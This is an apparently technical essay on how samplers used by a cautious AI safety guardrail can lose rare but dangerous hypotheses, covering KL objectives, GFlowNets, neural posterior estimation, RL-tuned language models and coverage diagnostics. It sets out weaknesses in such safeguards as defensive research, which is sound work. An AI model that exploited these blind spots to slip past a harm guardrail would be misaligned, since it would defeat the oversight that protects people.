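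Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, do without a grid. They work with models of chemical reactions in cells, and they argue that with many parameters it is almost impossible to be sure that sampling has covered every possible prediction. Their method, the *prediction profile likelihood*, starts from the prediction. It fixes a value z and asks how well the model can fit the data y if it has to predict z:

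PPL(z) = the maximum of log P(y|θ) over all parameter settings θ that predict z

The value z stays in the confidence interval if 2 · [LL* − PPL(z)] is below a threshold, where LL* is the log-likelihood of the best fit with no restriction on z. For 90% confidence the threshold is about 2.7, which means that some parameter setting must predict z and make the data at least 26% as likely as the best fit does. Repeating this test for a range of values gives the interval, and its upper end is the most pessimistic prediction still consistent with the data. If z is a probability of harm, the upper end is closely related to the cautious bound, except that a hypothesis qualifies by its fit relative to the best one instead of by its posterior weight.

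In the first example, a substance A turns into B and then into C, and only C is measured. If the measurements cover a long enough period, the method also gives finite limits for A and B. If they stop before C levels off, the profile for A becomes flat and the interval has no upper limit. This is useful for a safety check because it shows that the data can't exclude even very high values.

A more realistic example, a signaling pathway, has 14 unknown parameters and 33 simulated measurements. One profile takes roughly 100 to 1,000 optimizations, which is far less computation than evaluating 10^14 grid cells. Earlier work on a similar method suggests that the computation should grow only slightly faster than the number of parameters. But each profile covers only one prediction, so a guardrail would need a new profile, or at least its upper end, for each action.

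In tests on 100 simulated data sets from the smaller model, the intervals contained the true value about as often as their stated confidence, or somewhat more often. The confidence level applies to one prediction at a time, whereas the theorem for the plausible set covers all times and actions at once. Kreutz and colleagues can also include a prior by maximizing the posterior density instead of the likelihood. But a density changes when the modeler switches a parameter from a linear to a logarithmic scale, so the interval can change too, which doesn't happen with the likelihood alone.

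The optimizer can still get stuck on a poor fit, which makes PPL(z) too low and z look less compatible with the data than it is. Near the upper end of the interval, this makes the upper limit too low, and an incomplete search over a list errs in the same dangerous direction. Kreutz and colleagues refine the grid of z values until the profile is smooth and has no spurious local minima. This catches isolated failures, but the profile can be smooth and still be wrong if every run misses the same distant cluster of parameter settings.

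The method also needs a fixed set of equations with parameters that an optimizer can adjust gradually. At the plant, the optimizer could move in small steps from a hypothesis in which a gauge reads correctly to one in which it reads slightly low. It could reach a hypothesis in which the gauge is jammed only if the engineers had included jamming in the equations. Programs can seldom be adjusted this gradually, because changing one bit can turn a good explanation into one that predicts nothing sensible.

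## Which hypotheses a training objective lets a sampler drop

An amortized sampler uses a neural network to generate a whole hypothesis at once, rather than moving through the space of hypotheses in small steps. If its probabilities, q(τ), matched the posterior exactly, 459 draws would find hypothesis E from the five-row example with 99% probability. In practice the match is never exact. Training adjusts the network to reduce a measure of how far q is from the posterior, and the choice of measure affects which hypotheses the network drops.

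### Two directions of one divergence

The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, applied to two distributions over hypotheses. It is not symmetric, so it comes in two versions. With P for the whole posterior, they are

reverse: KL(q‖P) = the sum over all τ of q(τ) · ln[q(τ) ÷ P(τ|D)]

forward: KL(P‖q) = the sum over all τ of P(τ|D) · ln[P(τ|D) ÷ q(τ)]

Both are zero if q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. They differ in how they weight each hypothesis.

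The reverse divergence weights each term by q(τ), so a plausible hypothesis that the sampler never produces adds nothing to the sum. The sum grows large when the sampler often produces a hypothesis with almost no posterior probability. Minimizing it therefore keeps the sampler away from implausible hypotheses but lets it leave out plausible ones, which is why statisticians call this objective *mode-seeking*.

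The forward divergence is a *mass-covering* objective. It weights each hypothesis by P(τ|D), so every plausible hypothesis counts. As q(τ) approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, so leaving out even one plausible hypothesis makes the sum infinite. Implausible hypotheses have almost no weight, so including some of them increases the divergence only slightly.

Leaving out a hypothesis makes the divergence in the reverse direction positive, because the remaining probabilities must still add up to one. If q drops E and keeps the others in proportion, each remaining probability is 1/0.99 times its correct value. Every logarithm in the sum is then −ln 0.99, so their average, which is the divergence, is about 0.010 nats (the unit of divergence for natural logarithms).

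| Hypotheses that q drops | Reverse KL, in nats | Forward KL | Highest predicted harm that q can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.010 | Infinite | 0.30 |
| D and E | 0.051 | Infinite | 0.05 |
| C, D and E | 0.163 | Infinite | 0.02 |

Dropping E gives a reverse divergence of only 0.010, the same as shifting just under six percentage points of probability from B to A. The shift doesn't change the cautious bound, because q still produces all five hypotheses, but dropping E cuts the bound by two thirds. Neither divergence includes predicted harm, so training on the reverse divergence penalizes the two mistakes equally.

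Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, gives an example in which q is too simple to match the target. Two yes-or-no variables are both 1 with probability 3/4 and both 0 with probability 1/4, but q has to treat them as independent. Minimizing the reverse divergence puts all of q's probability on the first case and drops the second. Minimizing the forward divergence gives the first case 9/16, the second 1/16, and the remaining 3/8 to two combinations that can't occur.

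For a guardrail, missing a hypothesis is worse than including an impossible combination, because a missing hypothesis can make the system confidently wrong about harm. Bengio argues in his 2024 essay that a spurious hypothesis would at worst make the system too conservative, and that training can rule out such hypotheses by checking the network's own samples against the data.

Minka, by contrast, generally considers a mode-seeking objective the safest choice when q can fit the target only poorly, partly because the algorithms he studies probably won't converge with a mass-covering one. He also says mode-seeking objectives suit fitting mixture models, where many modes are mirror images of one another and make the same predictions, so losing one doesn't matter. This justification doesn't apply to a guardrail, because the modes that matter there make different predictions about harm.

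### Why a flexible network can still lose hypotheses

Large neural networks can represent far more complicated distributions than the one in Minka's example. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe what happens when q cannot reach zero divergence. If q is flexible enough, fully minimizing either divergence can give a good approximation of the whole posterior.

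Getting all the way there is the difficulty. Suppose that q(E) has fallen to 10^−6 and that q is otherwise about right. A network typically computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities, and each training step changes the scores in proportion to the gradient of the objective. For the forward divergence, the gradient for E's score is q(E) − P(E|D), or about −0.01. For the reverse divergence it is

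q(E) · (ln[q(E) ÷ P(E|D)] − KL(q‖P))

which is about −0.000009, roughly a thousandth as large. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes the same effect in language models that draft text, where low-probability words get almost no correction from the reverse divergence. The correction is also very irregular if training estimates the gradient from q's own samples, because E then turns up about once in a million draws.

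The objective can also have the wrong target. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, and they might train a hypothesis generator in the same way, rewarding hypotheses that explain the data well. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the reverse divergence from a reference model, where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. GX-Chen and colleagues show that perfect training would give each output a probability proportional to

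(its probability under the reference model) · exp(reward ÷ β)

If the reference model is the prior, the reward is ln P(D|τ) and β is 1, this target is exactly the posterior. But if β is 0.1, the likelihood is raised to the tenth power. If A and E had the same prior, A would be 60^10, or about 6 × 10^17, times as probable as E, instead of 60 times. More training would only bring the network closer to this lopsided target. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one output more than 2.6 × 10^43 times as probable as another. They find that coverage depends mainly on β and the sizes of the rewards, and that using the forward divergence for the penalty doesn't reliably improve it.

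Engineers might still prefer to minimize the forward divergence from the posterior itself. But that divergence is an average over the posterior, so estimating it directly requires posterior samples, which they usually lack because the network is supposed to provide them. The reverse divergence is an average over q, so they can estimate it with draws from their own network. For each draw they need only the product P(τ) · P(D|τ), because the sum in Bayes' rule adds a constant that doesn't depend on the network.

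*Jeffreys Flow* (2026) combines the two for problems in physics. It first runs parallel tempering, a form of MCMC with several chains at different "temperatures", to get approximate reference samples. It then trains the network to minimize a forward divergence from those samples plus a reverse divergence from the true target, which corrects errors in the samples. The forward term penalizes the network for dropping modes that appear in the reference samples. If parallel tempering never reached E, this term doesn't penalize the network for missing E, and the search problem has only moved to the earlier stage.

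### How small an error protects a rare hypothesis

A finite forward divergence rules out a complete miss, but the sampler may still produce a hypothesis far too rarely. To see how rarely, take a hypothesis with posterior weight p and suppose that KL(P‖q) is at most ε. Merging all the other hypotheses into one can't increase the divergence, so

p · ln[p ÷ q(τ)] + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q(τ))] ≤ ε

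Moving the terms that contain only p to the right gives

p · ln[1 ÷ q(τ)] + (1 − p) · ln[1 ÷ (1 − q(τ))] ≤ ε + H_b(p)

where H_b(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The second term on the left is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Solving for q(τ) gives a floor:

q(τ) ≥ exp(−(ε + H_b(p)) ÷ p)

For E, with p and ε both 0.01, the floor is about 0.0014, a seventh of the correct probability. At the floor, finding E with 99% probability would take about 3,400 draws instead of 459. For a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 and the same ε, the floor is 1.7 × 10^−8, or one draw in 60 million. ε therefore has to be small compared with p to be of much use. Samplers can also underweight hypotheses that aren't rare. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) notes that a sampler may put 1% of its probability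 on a mode that holds 40% of the target's.

*Total variation distance* is easier to interpret because it is the largest error in the probability that q assigns to any set of hypotheses. If the distance is 0.005, E keeps at least half its weight. Once the distance reaches the plausibility cut α, however, the sampler can completely miss a hypothesis that the cautious bound should include.

A small forward divergence also limits the total variation distance, by Pinsker's inequality. *TMPO* (2026), which concerns training image generators to give varied results, uses this to guarantee that no mode loses more than √(ε/2) of probability. The guarantee is useful for large modes, but when ε is 0.01 it permits a loss of 0.07, which is more than the combined probability of D and E. Reducing the permitted loss to 0.01 requires an ε of 0.0002.

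Some researchers prefer to avoid infinite values, which make training unstable. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) proposes the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares both distributions with a mixture of the two. It is always finite, and its forward component encourages q to cover regions that it may miss under the reverse divergence. But finiteness is a weakness when a hypothesis is rare. With even weighting, the penalty for dropping E is only about 0.0035 nats, about a third of the penalty under the reverse KL divergence.

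The *alpha divergences* are a family between the two KL divergences, indexed by a number r (most papers write it as α, but it is unrelated to the plausibility cut). In Minka's convention, r = 0 gives the reverse KL divergence and r = 1 the forward one. He shows that for r below 1, excluding a hypothesis of weight p adds p ÷ (1 − r) to the divergence. For E, this penalty is 0.02 at r = 0.5, 0.1 at r = 0.9 and 1 at r = 0.99, so the protection increases slowly at first and then very quickly.

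Intermediate values of r don't always keep every mode. In the example with the two linked variables, every r up to 0.5 drops the less probable case. At r = 0.6, q includes it but gives it a probability of 0.13% instead of 25%. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025), which studies approximations that treat variables as independent, lists as an open question whether some choice of r would preserve several components of the target.

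In *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, Li and Turner (2016) made a closely related family, the *Rényi divergences*, practical using only samples from q and values of the product P(τ) · P(D|τ). They tested several settings on neural networks with uncertain weights. The mass-covering settings generally gave better-calibrated uncertainty and the mode-seeking ones tended to reduce prediction error, but the best setting varied across datasets.

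Their analysis also shows that an estimate based on a limited number of samples from q is biased toward the ordinary reverse-KL objective. With one sample per estimate, the objective being estimated is reverse KL for every setting. This makes sense, because a hypothesis that q didn't draw can't affect the estimate. An engineer who chooses a mass-covering objective can therefore still get mode-seeking training if each estimate uses too few samples.

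The Rényi divergence of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio of P(τ|D) to q(τ) over all hypotheses. If that ratio is M, q gives every hypothesis at least 1/M of its correct probability, however rare it is. With M = 2, for example, q gives E a probability of at least 0.005, so 919 draws are enough, compared with 459 when sampling from P(τ|D) itself. An operator who knew M could also lower the plausibility cut to compensate.

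| Measure of error | Value if q drops only E | What the value guarantees for a hypothesis of weight p |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0035 | Nothing, if the value is about 0.35p or more |
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | Nothing, if the value is about p or more |
| Total variation | 0.010 | If the value is ε, q(τ) ≥ p − ε |
| Alpha divergence, r = 0.5 | 0.020 | Nothing, if the value is about 2p or more |
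| Forward KL | Infinite | If the value is ε, q(τ) ≥ exp(−(ε + H_b(p)) ÷ p) |
| Largest ratio P/q | Infinite | If the value is M, q(τ) ≥ p ÷ M |

The largest ratio, M, is the only measure in the table that protects every hypothesis separately and in proportion to its weight. It is very hard to measure, because calculating it means finding the hypothesis that the sampler underweights most. If the sampler has lost a hypothesis altogether, that hypothesis is the most underweighted, so testing only the hypotheses that q produces can make M look much smaller than it is.

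### Training on simulated data

*Neural posterior estimation* minimizes the forward divergence without samples from the real posterior. Engineers draw a hypothesis from the prior and use it to simulate a dataset. For the valve, they would pick the jammed gauge in 5% of simulations, the slightly low gauge in 15% and the working gauge in 80%, and generate a month-long log each time. The network takes the log as input and outputs a probability for each hypothesis. Training minimizes the average of −ln q(τ|D), where τ is the hypothesis that produced the log D.

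This works because picking a hypothesis and then simulating a log gives the same distribution of pairs as picking a log and then drawing a hypothesis from its posterior. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that each simulation provides one posterior sample for its own dataset, and that the network learns to interpolate between datasets. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) proves that this training is equivalent to minimizing the forward divergence, averaged over simulated datasets, because the two objectives differ only by the average entropy of the true posteriors, which doesn't depend on the network.

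The method is attractive for a cautious search because a network that assigns zero probability to a jammed gauge receives an infinite penalty whenever a jammed gauge produced the log. But the guarantee applies to the average over datasets the model might produce, and a guardrail has to work on one real dataset.

A network with a small average forward divergence can still have a large one on the real log. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an average of 0.01 can exceed 1 in at most 1% of cases. *Universality of Gaussian-Mixture Reverse Kernels in Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses the inequality to limit the share of contexts with a large divergence when the average is small. So a network with an average forward divergence of 0.01 nats may be off by one nat on one log in a hundred. At one nat, the floor on the probability the network gives a hypothesis with a posterior of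 1% is about 10^−46, which is too low to offer practical protection.

Real data might be an exception. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (2024) points out that the network trains on everything the model can generate, so it is less accurate if simulations seldom land near the observed data. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 simulated logs closely resemble the real one, and that a dangerous hypothesis has a posterior of 1% given logs like these. There is then a 37% chance that none of the 100 came from that hypothesis, in which case no example near the real log penalizes the network for giving the hypothesis a probability of zero. The network might still learn about the hypothesis from less similar logs, but that depends on how well it generalizes, not on the forward divergence.

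This gets much worse with a very broad prior. If engineers drew hypotheses at random from Bengio's prior over computer programs, hardly any would generate data that looked like a chemical plant's real record, let alone the mixture of measurements and text that a Scientist AI would train on.

Checks that average over simulated datasets can miss the problem too. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) describes a small model with eight unknown parameters and four measurements. A sampler that ignores the measurements and returns the prior passes the calibration test, because the simulations draw the true parameters from that same prior and so its 90% regions contain them 90% of the time. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) adds that a broad prior can include regions that the real data don't support at all, so the average partly reflects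 performance on irrelevant cases.

The accuracy argument in LawZero's 2026 safety case is also about averages. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the predictor's answers match the posterior's. This requirement doesn't determine which errors remain when training stops early, and the two KL divergences show how much those errors can differ. They then assume that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries whose error exceeds a shrinking margin goes to zero. They call the resulting guarantee "distributional" and say that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries. A query whose answer depends on a hypothesis like E could easily be one of these.

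## How learned samplers lose hypotheses, and how one can tell

*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, learn from the product P(τ) · P(D|τ), computed on the real data D, so unlike neural posterior estimation they need no simulated data. Yoshua Bengio helped develop them, and the 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues cites a GFlowNet for causal diagrams as a sign that amortized inference over theories is feasible.

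### Building a hypothesis piece by piece

A GFlowNet starts with an empty object and, at each step, either adds one piece or stops. Suppose a hypothesis about the chemical plant is a list of faults, and the only possible faults are a jammed gauge and a blocked relief pipe, which gives four hypotheses. Each hypothesis τ has a *reward*, which here is R(τ) = P(τ) · P(D|τ). Let the rewards, scaled to add up to 20, be 12 for no faults, 4 for the jammed gauge alone, 2 for the blocked pipe alone and 2 for both.

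We can picture 20 units of water entering at the empty list, with each hypothesis draining an amount equal to its reward. Either fault can come first, so two routes lead to the list with both faults, and one unit takes each. So 12 units drain at the start, 5 flow to "jammed gauge" (4 drain there and 1 goes on) and 3 flow to "blocked pipe" (2 drain there and 1 goes on). The network samples each step in proportion to the flow. From the empty list, it stops with probability 0.60, adds the jammed gauge with probability 0.25 and adds the blocked pipe with probability 0.15. It produces the list with both faults with probability 0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.10, which equals that list's share of the total reward.

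Keeping track of routes matters because the pieces of a large object can arrive in many orders. A diagram with five arrows has 120 of them. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety can also sample in proportion to reward, but only if there is a single way to build each object, as Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) explain in *Trajectory balance*. Their paper introduces the loss that many GFlowNets now use:

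loss(path) = ( ln [ Z · P_F(path) ÷ (R(τ) · P_B(path|τ)) ] )²

Here P_F(path) is the probability that the network takes this route to τ, and P_B(path|τ) is the probability of retracing the route when removing pieces from τ. Z is a single number that the network learns during training. For the route that starts with the jammed gauge and ends with both faults, Z · P_F is 20 × 0.05 = 1 and R · P_B is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the loss is zero.

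If the loss is zero on every path, then Z · P_F(path) = R(τ) · P_B(path|τ). Summing both sides over the paths that end at τ gives Z · q(τ) = R(τ), because the backward probabilities sum to one. Summing again over all hypotheses shows that Z is the total reward, which is the hard-to-compute sum in Bayes' rule, so the sampler matches the posterior exactly. The proof assumes that training gives every path a positive probability and reaches the lowest possible loss.

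### A network that trains on its own samples

The paths for training usually come from the network itself or from a slightly more random version of it. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proves that when they come from the network itself, the expected gradient for the forward steps is twice that of the reverse KL divergence, which is mode-seeking.

The gradient of the squared logarithm is twice the logarithm times the gradient of ln P_F(path). When the paths come from the network itself, the gradient of ln P_F averages to zero, because the probabilities of all paths sum to one. The learned number Z therefore doesn't affect the average gradient and only steadies the training. The remaining terms give the gradient of a reverse KL divergence between two distributions over paths, which is never smaller than the reverse KL divergence between the resulting distributions over hypotheses.

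A GFlowNet that trains only on its own samples can therefore miss some modes, as mode-seeking methods often do. Training it on paths from another source is no longer equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence. *Generative Flow Networks*, a 2025 thesis on learning causal diagrams, points out that the trajectory-balance loss then needs no correction, while the reverse KL divergence needs corrective weights that usually make its gradient very noisy.

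Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues measured the difference on causal diagrams with up to five variables, for which a computer can list the exact posterior. For each run, they drew 100 observations from a random diagram, choosing that number so that the posterior would have many modes. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sampler's distribution and the posterior.

| Variables | Possible diagrams | Divergence after training on own samples | Share of the posterior whose loss would give that divergence | Divergence after exploratory training |
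|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.022 | 6% | 0.0000004 |
| 4 | 543 | 0.123 | 31% | 0.000009 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.277 | 60% | 0.0005 |

The fourth column assumes natural logarithms and a sampler that drops some diagrams completely and keeps the others in proportion. The real samplers probably made a mixture of errors, but the percentages show how large a divergence of 0.277 is. Plain reverse KL training did about as badly with five variables, at 0.306, as the theorem predicts. The divergence of 0.0005 after exploratory training rules out the complete loss of any diagram with more than about 0.16% of the weight. That is a good result, but this problem can be solved without a sampler.

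Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, built the sampler that Bengio and colleagues cite. It builds a diagram by starting with unconnected variables and adding one arrow at a time, with a filter to exclude any arrow that would close a loop. The reward is the diagram's prior times the probability it gives the data. Training uses a related loss that compares single steps instead of whole paths, mixes in some random steps, and reuses stored ones.

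Deleu and colleagues compared this sampler with the exact posterior for 20 random networks of five variables. The sampler's probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones for every type of feature they checked, such as an arrow between two given variables or a chain of arrows from one to the other. This is good evidence that the sampler can estimate whether an arrow exists, but weak evidence that it finds rare diagrams, because missing a diagram with 1% of the weight changes the probability of a feature by at most about one percentage point. Deleu and colleagues also warn that the method may run into trouble as the dataset grows.

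### Coverage on larger targets

Researchers can measure coverage directly only if they already know where the modes are. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports results for twelve samplers, including several diffusion samplers, which turn random noise into a sample in many small steps. (The accompanying software also includes a GFlowNet, but the paper has few or no results for it.) Two of the targets were mixtures with 40 and 15 separate modes. Two others were distributions over small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and a classifier could assign each sample to one of ten classes.

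In two dimensions, every sampler but the simplest found all the modes in both mixtures, but in 50 and 200 dimensions, every sampler except the diffusion-based ones lost modes.

For the images, the table below gives a coverage score from 0 (all samples belong to one class) to 1 (samples are spread evenly over all ten). The last column is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), the average of ln[R(τ) ÷ q(τ)] over the sampler's own draws. It equals ln Z, where Z is the true total reward, minus the reverse KL divergence, so a higher value is supposed to mean a better fit.

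| Sampler | Coverage, digits | Coverage, clothing | ELBO, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bell curve (MFVI) | 0.000 | 0.000 | −58 |
| Mixture of bell curves (GMMVI) | 0.164 | 0.217 | −18 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) | 0.873 | 0.000 | −12,188 |
| Trained proposal with annealing (FAB) | 0.915 | 0.349 | −893 |
| Diffusion sampler (LDVI) | 0.951 | 0.608 | −16,228 |
| Diffusion sampler (GBS) | 0.796 | 0.621 | −2,199 |

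On the clothing images, the two samplers with by far the best ELBOs had some of the worst coverage. An engineer who chose a sampler by its ELBO would have picked one that produces very few kinds of image. This is partly because the samplers with better coverage often produced poor images, which the ELBO penalizes heavily. The ELBO is also a looser bound for methods that build a sample in many steps.

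The same problem affects the choice of settings. Starting the samplers from a narrow distribution, or training the starting distribution, raised the ELBO but often lost modes. Removing the sequential Monte Carlo step that copies promising samples and discards the rest had the opposite effect.

Even the coverage score is too coarse for a guardrail. A sampler that misses one of ten classes and spreads its samples evenly over the other nine scores 0.954, slightly more than the best result in the table. With 40 modes, a sampler that misses one can score 0.993. For the seven targets based on real data, Blessing and colleagues had neither a list of modes nor samples from the target, so they could report only the ELBO.

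### Language models after reinforcement learning

The natural generator for hypotheses written in ordinary language is a pretrained language model that is then trained further. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often makes a model better at solving a problem on the first attempt but worse at solving it at least once in several attempts.

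For example, suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. In ten attempts, it solves about 89% of the problems at least once. After training, it solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half never. Its first-attempt accuracy has risen from 20% to 45%, but its ten-attempt score has fallen from 89% to 50%. The ten-attempt score is the relevant one for a guardrail that searches for an alarming hypothesis, because the guardrail needs to find that hypothesis only once in many draws.

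Researchers disagree about the cause. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the reverse KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues instead blame the lopsided targets that developers set, partly by choosing a small β. They add that two outputs with the same reward keep their probability ratio from the reference model for any β.

Keeping that ratio is correct Bayesian inference if the reference model is the intended prior, because two hypotheses that explain the data equally well should keep their prior ratio. It becomes a problem if developers use a pretrained language model as a stand-in for the prior. An explanation that people seldom write about then starts with a low probability, and an excellent fit to the data raises it only by the same factor as it raises any familiar explanation that fits equally well.

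GX-Chen and colleagues propose increasing the rewards of good but unlikely outputs until all good outputs have the same probability in the target distribution. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this increased variety without reducing quality. The resulting sampler would no longer follow the posterior, but that might be acceptable in a search for the most alarming plausible hypothesis, since a program can check each candidate's plausibility separately.

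A third explanation is that maximizing average reward is itself the problem. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty counteracts the pressure towards a few outcomes but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to sampling in proportion to reward, as in a GFlowNet. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers answers that are simply right or wrong. The ideal target is then the reference model with all the wrong answers removed, but a network that writes one word at a time may be unable to represent it. The paper's qualitative prediction is that, with a small β, training then tends to settle for a model that repeats one or a few correct answers.

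*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, but only in the very weak sense that the best regularized model gives every option a positive probability if the reference model does. When the KL weight β is small, an option with a slightly lower reward than the best one can still have a probability far too low for any search to find it.

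Some remedies also depend on what the model already produces. *Beyond Mode Collapse* treats the forward KL divergence as the ideal objective but calls it intractable, so it has the model match a target within each group of answers the model has just sampled. This can stop one good answer in a group from crowding out the others, but it can't bring back an answer the model never samples.

### Why the samples look fine

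Suppose a GFlowNet has dropped hypothesis E from the five-row example but keeps A to D in proportion, so their probabilities are all slightly too high. If its learned Z is 99% of the true total, the two errors cancel. The trajectory-balance loss is then exactly zero on every path the network samples, so further training on its own samples doesn't change the network.

The *effective sample size* looks perfect too. It estimates how many draws from the true posterior a sample is equivalent to, based on how much the weights R(τ) ÷ q(τ) vary from draw to draw. Here all the weights are equal, so 1,000 draws count as 1,000. The weights are also equal for a network that produces only hypothesis A and has learned a Z that is 60% of the true total. In experiments by Blessing and colleagues, the effective sample size (as a fraction of the draws) was often close to 0 or 1 when the target had several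 modes, so it gave little indication of how severe the collapse was.

The ELBO falls when a mode disappears, by 0.010 if the sampler loses only E and by 0.51 if it keeps only A. But detecting the fall requires knowing ln Z, which requires summing over all hypotheses. An ELBO that has stopped rising looks the same whether the sampler has found all the modes or only some of them.

A sampler that produces E very rarely is almost as hard to detect as one that never does. If q(E) is 10^−6 instead of 0.01, the loss on a path to E is about 85, but the sampler takes such paths so rarely that they add only 0.00008 to the average loss.

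Statisticians sometimes estimate the probability that the next draw will be new by counting the items that have appeared only once. If 20 of 1,000 draws are hypotheses that appeared once, the estimate is about 2%. It covers only hypotheses that the sampler can still produce. If the sampler has lost E, the estimate can fall to zero while E still has 1% of the posterior.

### Tests that bring in outside information

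A test for missing hypotheses needs information that did not come from the sampler. Some tests get it by simulating data from a known hypothesis, and others by searching for hypotheses with a method other than the sampler.

| Test | What the result is about | Can it reveal a hypothesis that the sampler never produces? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | An average over simulated datasets | Yes, if the prior generates it often enough |
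| Coverage of credible regions | An average over simulated datasets | Yes, but a small loss needs thousands of simulations |
| Pareto-smoothed importance sampling | The query at hand | No, only one that the sampler produces too rarely |
| Planted hypotheses | The query at hand | Yes, if it is one of those planted |
| Independent long runs | The query at hand | Yes, if another run finds it |

Talts and colleagues (2018) introduced the first test in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. In each round, the tester draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, and runs the sampler on that dataset to get, say, 99 hypotheses. The tester then ranks the true hypothesis among the 99 by some quantity, such as predicted harm. If the sampler is exact, all 100 positions are equally likely.

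In the valve example, the prior picks the jammed gauge in 5% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, an exact sampler puts the true hypothesis in the top position about 10 times. A sampler that never produces a jammed gauge puts it there about 60 times, because in each of the 50 or so rounds with a jammed gauge, the true hypothesis predicts more harm than any hypothesis the sampler produces. This difference is easy to detect. But if the jammed gauge has a prior probability of one in a million, it takes three million rounds to have a 95% chance that the prior picks it at least once.

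The choice of ranking quantity also matters. If the tester ranked hypotheses by expected pressure on an ordinary day instead of by predicted harm, a sampler could pass while losing the hypotheses that a guardrail needs. Whatever the quantity, the test checks the sampler's average behavior over simulated datasets, so a pass doesn't show that the sampler works on this month's log.

A *coverage test* uses the same simulations. If a sampler's 90% regions are correct, they contain the true hypothesis 90% of the time. A sampler that always drops 1% of the posterior but is otherwise perfect has 89.1% coverage, and distinguishing this from 90% takes more than 4,000 simulated datasets. The test is much better at detecting general overconfidence, where the regions are too small.

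*A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans et al., 2022) used coverage to test the main neural methods and older ones that keep only simulations resembling the data. Every method tested could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging several separately trained networks helped, plausibly because one network may keep a hypothesis that another has lost.

Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) later developed *balanced neural ratio estimation*, which trains a network to distinguish matching pairs of hypothesis and data from mismatched ones, with an added constraint that makes its estimates less confident when simulations are scarce. The resulting posteriors were conservative in all their benchmarks, at every number of simulations. This helps scientists who need trustworthy error bars. But the posteriors are conservative only in their average coverage, so the posterior for a particular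 dataset can still be overconfident.

To check the sampler on one query, an operator needs a test that uses the real data. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao et al., 2018) proposes one based on the weights R(τ) ÷ q(τ). The test fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights to estimate how heavy their tail is. If the shape parameter, k, exceeds about 0.7, a few draws dominate and estimates based on the sample are unreliable.

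The test can detect a sampler that produces E with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, because E's weight is then about a hundred times the others'. But this works only if the sampler draws E at least once, which has a 63% chance of happening in 10,000 draws and less than a 10% chance in 1,000. If it never draws E, the weights can all be equal, with no heavy tail for the test to detect.

Planting hypotheses avoids this problem. If the engineers already suspect that the gauge might have jammed, they can write that hypothesis down and compare its reward and its probability under the sampler with those of a hypothesis that the sampler often produces. If the jammed gauge has a thirtieth of the reward but a millionth of the probability, the sampler has almost lost it. With a GFlowNet, the engineers can compute the trajectory-balance loss on a path that leads to the planted hypothesis. This takes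 one calculation, whereas a million ordinary draws might not include the path.

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues used a similar check when they trained GFlowNets to design molecules. The roughly 10^16 candidates were too many to list, so they set some molecules aside and tested whether the network gave higher probabilities to those with higher rewards. The correlation was considerably better with trajectory balance than with the two earlier training losses. For safety, it would be more informative to look at each large error than at the overall correlation, because a single lost molecule barely changes the correlation.

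If a sampler gives adequate probability to all of 300 planted hypotheses, its failure rate on hypotheses of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound may not hold for hypotheses that nobody has thought of, because somebody had to think of the planted ones. The sampler is needed for the hypotheses nobody has thought of, since an engineer who had already thought of a dangerous hypothesis could add it to the guardrail's list directly.

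Long runs of a different method can find hypotheses that nobody thought of. Deleu and colleagues applied their GFlowNet to 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells and compared it with two MCMC samplers. All three covered a similar variety of diagrams, but the older MCMC sampler found the highest-scoring group of equivalent diagrams. The GFlowNet's own samples could not have shown that it had missed this group.

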